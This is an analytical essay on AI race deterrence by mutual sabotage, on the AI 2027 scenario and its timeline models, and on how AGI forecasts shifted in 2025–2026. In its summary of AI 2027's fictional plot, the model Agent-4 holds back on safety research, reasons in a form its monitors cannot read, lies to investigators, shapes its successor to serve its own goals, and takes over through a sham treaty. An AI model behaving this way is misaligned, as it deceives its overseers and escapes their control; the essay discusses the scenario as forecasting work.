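| Failed race costs no more than stopping | 100% |
| Failed race costs 5 more | 95% |
| Failed race costs 5 more, plus a penalty of 95 | 50% |
| Failed race costs 5 more, but stopping earns a deal worth 50 | 48% |

RAND's objection therefore depends on whether losing the project is the worst thing that can happen to a state that races. If it is, sabotage has to be nearly perfect.

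The first of Hendrycks and Khoja's two replies is that MAIM can be useful even against a rival that refuses to stop. Sabotage aimed at an intelligence recursion might push the rival towards less risky methods, and the rival would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. If it ignored every warning, other states would at least know its intentions. This may be true, but it changes MAIM's aim from deterring a race to slowing and observing one.

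The ability to defend against sabotage could even encourage a state to race. Suppose sabotage would succeed 97% of the time, which makes racing just short of worthwhile in the first version of the example. If the state can spend 10 on defences that lower the figure to 80%, racing is worth 100 − 84 − 10 = 6, so the state should pay for the defences and race.

Their second reply is that no state would pursue superintelligence regardless of the consequences if it expected such a robust response, with possibly worse to follow. This meets the objection by supplying the missing penalty, but it also means that deterrence comes mostly from the most severe threats on the escalation ladder. Abecassis makes the same point using strategists' distinction between denial (making an action fail) and punishment (making it painful even if it succeeds). He thinks sabotage can probably only delay an AI project,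 so MAIM would have to rely on punishment, which tends to be less stable. The threat must also be believable, and both an American president and a Chinese leader might doubt that China would risk nuclear war over a training run.

The value of winning matters as much as the penalty. If leaders thought superintelligence might well escape their control, they might value a win at 20, and the threshold would fall to 80% even without a penalty. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a similar approach to model two states that can each race or pause, and calculates how severe the dangers must be before a moratorium is in their own interest.

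*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a reason to expect states to undervalue those dangers. In its model, each of two rivals counts the damage a catastrophe would do to itself but not the equal damage to the other, so both deploy AGI too early even when they understand the risk. Sharing the prize makes each less eager to be first, much like the deal in the example. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that in a single round between the United States and China, both sides choose sabotage although cooperation would bring the most growth. The rivalry becomes less stable when pre-emptive strikes are possible. Cooperation becomes more plausible when the model includes risks that build up for both sides, such as misuse and misalignment. These models lend some support to the forecast that states will sabotage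 each other, but they don't show that mutual sabotage would lead to a safe balance.

### How well sabotage would work

The example treats *s* as a given, but people disagree widely about its value. Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier AI is very exposed to sabotage. It needs hardware worth billions of dollars, in buildings so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Most laboratories have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

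Abecassis is more doubtful. Developers monitor training runs closely and can restore a copy saved before the damage. Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In war games he has watched or taken part in, the United States and China regularly sabotage each other's AI projects, which slows both projects but doesn't stop them. To prevent superintelligence rather than just delay it, an attacker would also have to succeed every time. If each act of sabotage had a 90% chance of working, a developer that tried ten times would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

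Models with the hacking abilities that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's agents showed in 2026 should make it easier for a state with access to them to break into a data centre. But the companies that own the data centres have the same models, usually earlier, and can use them to find and fix their own security flaws. If China is the one trying to catch up, it would probably be attacking with weaker models than the defender has.

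Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, explain why better defence would be dangerous under MAIM. If AI made the leading projects very hard to hack, and better surveillance kept out spies and saboteurs, states would lose the intermediate options for sabotage and have only missiles left. A government might then fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed that a rival was training a decisive model there.

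Missiles are poorly suited to a limited attack. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues argue that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney adds that China apparently can't launch a long-range strike on the United States that Americans would know to be non-nuclear. Even a cyberattack carries some risk of nuclear escalation, since the Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging one. Delaney thinks attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish during a war over Taiwan, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race makes such a war more likely.

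The value of *s* will probably fall. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better chips, better algorithms and training spread over many sites to make giant data centres unnecessary for any given level of capability. A reader of Delaney's review calculated that if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that costs $1 billion to train now would cost about $4 million in five years, making the project small enough for a state to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja present MAIM as a way to gain some years, so the fall in *s* is less an objection to their argument than a limit on how long governments would have to negotiate something better.

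Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider deterrence temporary and risky, but they don't reject it, because an unrestrained race could also end in nuclear war and they can't say which would be more dangerous. Time gained through sabotage might allow progress on alignment. But governments under constant threat might also train AI systems to outwit and overpower rivals, which is a poor basis for building systems that people can control. They prefer international cooperation, with verification and penalties for breaking the rules.

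### Exposed or fortified data centres

The RAND critics have since developed an alternative that reverses much of the advice in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, with no single moment when one country could seize dominance. He therefore argues that the United States and China should promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, and hide, disperse and fortify their infrastructure so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, likewise proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient, drawing on the measures that stabilized the nuclear rivalry.

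The two camps would give opposite advice to a government deciding whether to build its next data centre under a mountain. If progress is gradual, as Mazarr argues, fortifying the data centre makes rivals less tempted to attack it. But if an intelligence recursion can produce a sudden lead, a rival would see the same building as preparation to seize that lead, and would think it had to stop the attempt before construction ended.

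Delaney recommends a few measures to people on both sides, chiefly research into verification and alignment. With reliable inspections, a state that feared a recursion could check for one before attacking, and a state not planning one could prove it.

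## The AI 2027 scenario and how its predictions have fared

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how a race to superintelligence might go. It appeared a month after Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published their proposal for deterring such a race. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, wrote the scenario with Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, the leading competitive forecaster Eli Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander turned the others' drafts into a readable story. Rodriguez and Cox report that millions of people have read it, including US Vice President Vance.

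Kokotajlo and colleagues began with the present and repeatedly asked what would happen next. When they reached an ending, they scrapped the draft and started again, many times. They say they also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

Kokotajlo's record gave readers some reason to take the project seriously. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published a similar scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in which he predicted models that reason step by step and American controls on chip exports. *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander's announcement of the new scenario on Astral Codex Ten, also lists some of the earlier scenario's errors, such as a predicted rise in AI propaganda that never came.

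### From unreliable agents to superintelligence

The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. In 2025 its AI agents look impressive in demonstrations but often bungle real tasks. OpenBrain focuses on AI that can speed up AI research, and each model helps build the next.

| Date in the scenario | Model | Ability | Speed of algorithmic progress, compared with no AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
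| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Codes well under careful management | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Nearly matches top experts at designing and running experiments | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Outperforms the best human coders | 4 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Outperforms every human AI researcher | 50 times |

In the scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3 in March 2027, which match 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed. This makes algorithmic progress only four times as fast, because extra coding brings diminishing returns and other parts of research hold it back. AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress to growing compute, so overall progress only doubles. It dates the later steps by estimating how long human researchers alone would need for each one, then shortening that time to allow for help from AI. The resulting timeline runs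 from a superhuman coder in March to superintelligence in December.

China merges its AI research into a single effort in mid-2026, and in February 2027 its spies steal Agent-2. The theft keeps China only a few months behind, and OpenBrain's managers cite the narrow lead whenever someone proposes slowing down.

By September, Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that it has goals its developers did not intend. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks, but OpenBrain could check its honesty only in a few areas. It also reasons in strings of numbers instead of English, so the older models that monitor it can't follow its thinking. Agent-3 nevertheless finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some safety research, as if they had been holding back. The human safety researchers circulate a memo about this and other warning signs, and in October a whistleblower leaks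 it to the press. The government then joins the company in an oversight committee, which has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while China is two months behind.

In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests, and officials come to depend on Agent-5's advice. American and Chinese AI systems direct a huge military build-up, then negotiate a peace treaty under which a jointly designed AI replaces them both. The treaty is a sham that protects the AIs' own goals. In mid-2030 the new system kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

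In the "slowdown" ending, two members vote the other way. OpenBrain cuts the link between Agent-4's copies, questions them separately and catches them in contradictory lies. It shuts Agent-4 down and builds less capable models that reason in readable English. The president protects OpenBrain's lead by using the Defense Production Act to transfer rival companies' compute to it, which raises its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. Researchers manage to align the later models, and superintelligence arrives in April 2028. Most people become much better off, but a small committee of executives and officials controls the AI. The team wrote this branch to show a more hopeful outcome as well, but doesn't recommend it. The team first depicted a plan it favours in *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026.

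### Why 2027

When AI 2027 came out, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for the intelligence explosion, but their median dates were later. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, and his colleagues' medians ranged from the late 2020s to the early 2030s. A forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think the event will probably come after 2028. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

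*Comments on AI 2027* criticizes the title as an odd choice, because the scenario's authors' own beliefs implied that events would probably discredit the warning shortly before people needed it. In November 2025, the scenario's authors added a note to the website explaining the difference between their most likely year and their median estimates, but by then many readers had taken 2027 to be the prediction.

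### How the original model worked

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI agent that finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company would also have to be able to run 30 of these agents for each of its research engineers, using 5% of its compute.

Their simpler method extended METR's time horizons. It began in March 2025 with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, which doubled every 4.5 months. Nikola Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about 1.5 working months. Lifland chose ten working years, because METR's tasks are tidier than real work. Each gave a 40–45% chance that growth would speed up, with every doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. In that case, the time needed for *n* doublings is

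4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(*n*−1)) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) months

| Forecaster | Doublings needed | Time if doublings stay at 4.5 months | Time if each is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| Lifland | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

These central values give dates between August 2027 and early 2031. The full model drew thousands of values at random, added some months for making the system cheap and fast, and then shortened the wait because AI would already be speeding up research. An error in the code exaggerated this speedup and made the median date about nine months too early.

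Lifland and Jurkovic preferred a second method, "benchmarks and gaps". They estimated when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering tasks with objective scores. They added the months AI would need to progress from there to handling real work at an AI company, where codebases are very large and not every task comes with a test. In April 2025 the two methods gave Lifland medians of 2027 and 2028. After allowing for things the models left out, he settled on 2030 and Jurkovic on 2028.

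### A curve that speeds up by assumption

The most detailed criticism came from titotal (2025), a pseudonymous computational physicist, whose *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* pointed out that the accelerating curve reaches an infinite time horizon on a fixed date. The total in the formula above can never exceed 45 months, however many doublings are needed. A forecaster who accepts the curve must therefore expect a superhuman coder by about the end of 2028, apart from the adjustment for cost and speed. When a Reddit user set the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the most likely arrival date was still in 2026, though the median moved to 2035.

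The 10% figure had little evidence behind it, and the original model didn't vary it. If each doubling were 5% shorter than the one before instead of 10%, Lifland's 37 months would become 51. titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points. Both fitted closely, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. For the second method, the write-up included a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the code used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves.

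Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded several mistakes and paid titotal $500 for finding them. They also agreed that a graph they had circulated did not represent the model's typical results. But they defended using judgment where they had no data, and thought that increasing the length of tasks AI can do might well get easier as the tasks get longer, since going from 100 years to 1,000 seems a smaller step than going from one day to ten days. Lifland's revised medians were later, at 2029 and 2030, but his models still gave a 25–40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

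*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the criticism but argues that the critique sometimes demands too close a match with past data. That seems fair, since extending a straight line from 11 points also requires judgment. The stronger charge is that the model looked like independent support for the forecasters' intuitions when it mostly restated them. Lifland and Jurkovic came close to accepting this in December 2025, when they added a disclaimer that the forecast relied heavily on intuitive judgment.

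Growth has sped up since, but less than the accelerating curve implied. On that curve, the doubling time would have fallen to about 2.5 months by November 2026, even before counting any help from AI. METR's latest figure is 3.6 months.

### FutureSearch's slower forecast

Forecasters at the company FutureSearch used the second method too, but their median was 2032, or 2033 after allowing for outside events. They roughly agreed with Lifland and Jurkovic about RE-Bench but disagreed about what came after it. The table gives median estimates in months, at the 2024 pace of progress.

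| Gap between RE-Bench and a superhuman coder | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Handling long tasks | 18 | 12.7 |
| Working in very large codebases | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or other supplied feedback | 6 | 18.3 |
| Managing several connected projects | 1.4 | 2 |
| Learning skills specific to frontier AI | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Becoming cheap and fast enough | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Unforeseen difficulties | 5.5 | 14.7 |

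Schwarz explains in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* that the biggest disagreement was about feedback. Developers train models on tasks whose results they can check. If a project takes a person six months, gathering examples and checking the results may take about as long, and Schwarz doubted that anyone could train an AI to do such work much faster than that. FutureSearch also expected the price of running a model to fall about tenfold a year, not fiftyfold, and thought that large teams of agents might have trouble coordinating. Outside the model, its forecasters allowed for government intervention and for companies that have setbacks or other priorities.

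The point about feedback has held up fairly well, since METR still finds AI much stronger on work with a checkable result than on work that needs judgment. A year later, however, FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) moved the forecast from 2032 to 2031 because events had matched the scenario more closely than its forecasters expected.

### The authors' own grades

In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo conclude that progress on measurable quantities in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, an event the scenario places 13 months after its publication would happen after 20 months, and the events of 2027 would stretch from late 2027 to mid-2029. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

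| In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
| The leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached that value by October |
| The leader is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | The top American companies were 0–2 months apart |

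AI Futures Project got the 65% by grouping the predictions into categories before averaging, because seven of the 15 were about compute and would otherwise have dominated the average. Without the grouping, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. Time horizons had grown 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the model in which a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as the faulty graph showed.

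In August 2026 the forecasters raised their estimate to roughly 70–90%. But they had also dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, and their SWE-bench prediction had clearly missed. The higher estimate therefore doesn't by itself show that events were catching up with the scenario.

The forecasters judged the section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", very accurate. They rated the section on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", much lower because they saw no sign that China had merged its AI projects or made acquiring compute an overriding priority. Their largest numerical error was about how much attention the public pays to AI. The survey they had chosen to measure this showed no increase, but they believed that AI had become much more prominent and wondered whether they had picked the wrong measure. They may be right, but if they explain away a miss this way,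 they should examine their hits just as strictly.

The authors chose the measures and weights, and for some quantities they estimated both the predicted and the actual values. One of these is uplift, which here means how many times faster software research goes with AI help. After METR's first trial they lowered their estimate of uplift for early 2025, which put progress further behind the scenario's schedule. The AI Futures Project (2026) told a reader that this arguably made the grade too harsh, so the authors' judgments haven't all worked in their favour. They also published every quantitative prediction and its result, so others can redo the calculations.

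A wider group made similar errors. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of forecasts for 2025. According to the AI Futures Project, respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. They also expected AI companies to earn only about half of their actual revenue. The AI Futures Project helped to write the analysis, so it isn't a fully independent check.

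Research speed may be on track for AI 2027's end-of-2026 predictions, but the ability to finish long tasks appears to be behind. In the scenario, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by then. METR estimates that Anthropic's overall progress has doubled, which would put the company at about that level or above it if METR is right that AI is the main cause. For a path as fast as the scenario's, the project's model also predicted an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks. METR puts the 50% horizon of recent models at about one working week. If 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, they are now about a working day, which is more than a year behind the prediction at the current doubling time. This comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks since the prediction. Even so, a single percentage for the pace of progress hides a large difference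 between the two measures.

### What a detailed scenario is good for

A full story has to answer questions that a probability distribution leaves open. *AI 2027* specifies who monitors Agent-4, what the monitors can understand and what officials do with inconclusive evidence, so readers can see which assumption they reject and change it. For example, Steven Veld's *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026) gives OpenBrain two American rivals only a month behind, which is closer to the real industry. In such a race, a company would find it much harder to stop and investigate a suspicious model.

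The detail also lets readers check the forecast against events, but a long story has so many details that some will match by chance. FutureSearch, for example, compares the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic with a passage in which OpenBrain sidelines or fires staff who sympathise with AI safety. Both involve officials who distrust people concerned about safety, but a government punishing a company is different from a company removing employees. The predicted Chinese AI project, which has not appeared, is a more useful test because the prediction was specific enough to fail clearly.

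Vivid details can lead people to rate a story as more probable than a simpler version of it, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Each added detail makes the story less likely. If a story needs ten things to happen and each has an 80% chance given the ones before, the whole story has about an 11% chance. Lifland made a similar point about the AI's goals in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He recalled that the team had given the specific goals in the story a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%, and said that any particular answer would be unlikely.

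Most of these details could change without affecting the main warning. Humanity could still lose control of its AI if the theft of Agent-2 failed or the whistleblower stayed silent. But the race ending requires AI research to accelerate sharply, the resulting systems to be misaligned, and the people in charge to continue despite signs of trouble. If each of these had an even chance given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be one in eight, however convincing the scenario's individual scenes are.

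## How forecasts of AGI moved in 2025 and 2026, and what followed

After *AI 2027* came out, its forecasters repeatedly revised their dates, moving them later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. By November 2026 they expected the main milestones at least as soon as they had at publication. Officials, journalists and campaigners drew lessons from the revisions, often without noticing which milestone had moved.

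The AI Futures Project's forecasts focus on three milestones. An Automated Coder is AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. A Superhuman AI Researcher can replace the company's researchers too, so it also needs good judgment about which experiments to run. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group uses TED-AI as its definition of AGI, which is stricter than the definitions many authors use.

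Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have the longest public record of AGI forecasts. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their median forecasts up to January 2026, and the group's later updates give the medians since then.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | TED-AI | 2028 | 2031 |
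| July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | TED-AI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | TED-AI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | TED-AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| April 2026 | TED-AI | About 1.5 years earlier than in January | About 1.5 years earlier than in January |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
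| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The largest change is in Lifland's forecast, between the last two rows. In August he gave even odds that an Automated Coder would arrive by January 2030, and in November he expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, which is harder to build, in 2027. His and Kokotajlo's forecasts had changed much more in earlier years. Lifland's median for AGI was 2060 in 2021, and Kokotajlo's was around 2050 in early 2020.

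### Why the dates moved

Kokotajlo had already moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, when Lifland and Jurkovic's work on the gaps between benchmarks and real jobs persuaded him that the last steps would take longer. In August he moved it to the end of 2029 after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Greenblatt had thought models might reach an eight-hour time horizon by then, but GPT-5's was only a little over two hours. Lifland changed his forecast in July after correcting errors in his model and because METR had found that AI slowed experienced programmers down.

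In December 2025 the group published the AI Futures Model, which put full coding automation three to five years later than its earlier model had. The new model follows the growth of effective compute, with AI speeding up research more as it improves. The forecaster has to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need, and in the first version the group based this estimate on METR's time horizons. Lifland adjusted the results before adopting them. He moved the Automated Coder about a year and a half later, and moved TED-AI about a year and a half earlier because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design and the wider economy.

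Over the winter, the evidence began to favor shorter timelines. METR had tested several new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, by the time AI Futures Project published its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) in April. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new pace, so perhaps a third of the roughly year-and-a-half shift in his forecast came from lowering this requirement.

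The August revision was smaller and came mostly from better methods. The forecasters had become unhappy with time horizons because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two other ways to set the level, using revenue and uplift (how many times faster software engineers work with AI).

### How newspapers reported the revisions

Several newspapers reported in January 2026 that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast of when AI might destroy humanity. According to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, his team had moved its forecast for autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s and now expected superintelligence in 2034.

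The AI Futures Project objected that such stories compared the year the authors had thought most likely, 2027, with new dates that came from running the model with every input set to its median. Those inputs were also Lifland's, which the model's website showed by default, but the newspapers attributed the results to Kokotajlo. On a consistent measure, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by less than three years, from 2028 to December 2030. His median for the Automated Coder was late 2029.

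The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later, but they exaggerated the change. The group accepted some of the blame because it had not reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently.

### The uplift calculation of August 2026

In August the group also published a version of the uplift method simple enough to do by hand. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call it the best simple model for predicting an Automated Coder. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the model follows uplift minus 1, the part that AI adds, and assumes that it doubles at a steady rate:

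months to wait = *D* × log₂((*A* − 1) ÷ (*u* − 1))

Here *u* is today's uplift, *D* is the doubling time in months and *A* is the uplift that an Automated Coder would give. Kokotajlo's median estimates were *u* = 2, *D* = 5 and *A* = 20. The part that AI adds must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2 doublings. At five months each, that takes 21 months, from mid-August 2026 to May 2028.

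| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Doublings needed | Months | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.6 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 10 months | 4.2 | 42 | Early 2030 |
| Present uplift of 4 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 | Spring 2030 |
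| Threshold of 32 | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 and doubling time of 10 months | 6.6 | 66 | Early 2032 |

Halving the estimate of what AI adds today adds only one doubling, or five months, to the wait, but halving the estimated speed of growth doubles the whole wait. This is useful because nobody knows the present uplift well. METR's trial results from February imply an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an April survey. If people always exaggerate what AI adds by the same factor, the estimated doubling time will still be correct.

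The evidence for the doubling time is thin. In Anthropic's staff surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the part that AI adds grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, and doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because the second survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which was well above the company's usual trend. Kokotajlo then settled on five months, partly out of respect for Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower. But the two survey figures are hard to compare, because the first is the median for 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean from a different survey. If the true starting figure had been 1.5, the raw doubling time would have been 2.7 months instead of two.

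Steady doubling may also fail near the end, when the remaining tasks are the hardest for AI. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, suggested that uplift might stall because engineers can't trust what the models produce, even if their narrow technical skills keep improving. His median forecast for the Automated Coder was January 2029.

Kokotajlo took his final answer, November 2027, from the full model, in which AI also speeds up the research that improves it. The revenue and time-horizon methods gave him similar dates. According to the AI Futures Project, he thought this agreement was some reason for more confidence, since he had guessed the inputs without working out the results first. The agreement is fairly weak support, though, because he guessed the inputs to all three, and the forecasters acknowledged that they might have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views.

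### What METR's report changed in November

Less than three months later, METR published its study of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues took it to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7. On that measure, events were five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, the chance of so large an effect by November had been less than 4%.

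The forecasters used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. A straight-line extension of the recent trend in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing worthwhile experiments, gave July or September 2027. Extending the growth in uplift that staff reported gave mid-2028. They also ran the full model many times and kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. The median date in those was February 2027.

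This filter discards more than 96% of the simulations and leaves the most extreme ones. That is right if 1.7 is correct, but METR would not have been surprised by an overall speedup as low as 1.3, in which case the filter would keep the wrong simulations. When the forecasters also required a speedup of only 1.2 in May, the dates moved later. They concluded that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

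Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks the forecasts moved too quickly. He at first largely endorsed METR's findings, and assumed in his own calculations that AI made Anthropic's researchers 7 times as fast, a more cautious figure than the 12 they reported. He now points out that if 7 were right, Anthropic should be more willing to lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI, and he doubts its researchers would agree. When OpenAI asked its staff a similar question, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep using frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speedup of about 1.3 times.

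This is a better way to ask, because people find it easier to exaggerate a multiple than to say they would give up most of their colleagues. But the OpenAI question compared new models with GPT-5.2, which was already useful, so 1.3 leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 contributed. Tadepalli also expects the true figure to be somewhat higher. He notes that Google DeepMind caught up with OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn, though many people had thought its internal models were worse. That would be surprising if the quality of a company's internal AI already determined how fast it progressed.

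### How much of the disagreement is about milestones

Other forecasters give much later dates. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions) when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The institute polled them in April and May, when Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was mid-2028.

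Karpathy's earliest date for AGI was about six years after Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder, which was late 2029 in January 2026. But an AI that can replace programmers may still be a poor lawyer, so TED-AI is a fairer comparison. In November 2025, Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was 2030 and Lifland's was 2035. If Karpathy meant something similar by AGI, he disagreed with Kokotajlo by at least five years, but his earliest date was about the same as Lifland's median.

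In January 2026, Kokotajlo expected about a year between the Automated Coder and TED-AI, and Lifland about three. With gaps that short, it matters fairly little which milestone a forecast uses. But someone could share their date for automated coding, say, 2030, and still not expect AI to master every office job until 2050. Tadepalli thinks most of the dispute is about the time between the two milestones. People with long timelines tend to argue that AI would still need data from fields outside AI research, which may be slow to collect. METR's report is about AI research at one company, so it can't show whether they are right.

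Even within programming, a model's time horizon depends heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the 50% time horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check at about 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks. It puts the horizon on tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies at a half to a third of METR's. The same model can have horizons that differ by a factor of 40 to 60, so a forecaster who looks mostly at one end of that range will expect a very different date from one who looks mostly at the other.

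A forecaster can also expect one milestone sooner, and another later, than someone with similar evidence does. For example, one commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) expected an Automated Coder sooner than Lifland did but TED-AI later.

OpenAI's plan to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is a goal, not a median forecast. Sam Altman said when he announced it that "we may totally fail". Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, meaning AI with the intellectual ability of a Nobel prizewinner across most fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but argues that it was too vague and unlikely to come true. It adds that it would have been better if Anthropic had also made intermediate predictions, so that outsiders could judge its progress before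 the deadline.

The record of the past 18 months counts somewhat against later dates for AGI. Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with what happened in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who also underestimated progress in a 2025 article on AGI by 2030, suggests that whatever those heads expect in six months will probably take between six and 18. But people can underestimate AI's progress over 18 months and still be right that the last few professions will take decades to automate.

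### How the lengthening entered politics

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said on 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, that "Doomer narratives were wrong". He was referring to predictions that one leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a superintelligence. Instead, he said, the best models had similar scores, kept overtaking one another and were specialising in different skills. According to Fortune (2025), he also expected AI's economic effects to be more decentralised and more dependent on people than many had feared. *David Sacks is correct* (2025), a post on the widely read economics blog Marginal Revolution, endorsed his statement.

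Sacks was right that the race was close, and it was closer than *AI 2027* had predicted. But an intelligence explosion is supposed to begin once AI takes over AI research, which the scenario placed in 2027. Several companies had built similar models by August 2025, but they had relied mostly on human researchers, so the closeness of the race was weak evidence about what would happen after AI took over the research. Sacks acknowledged that the situation could change, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025).

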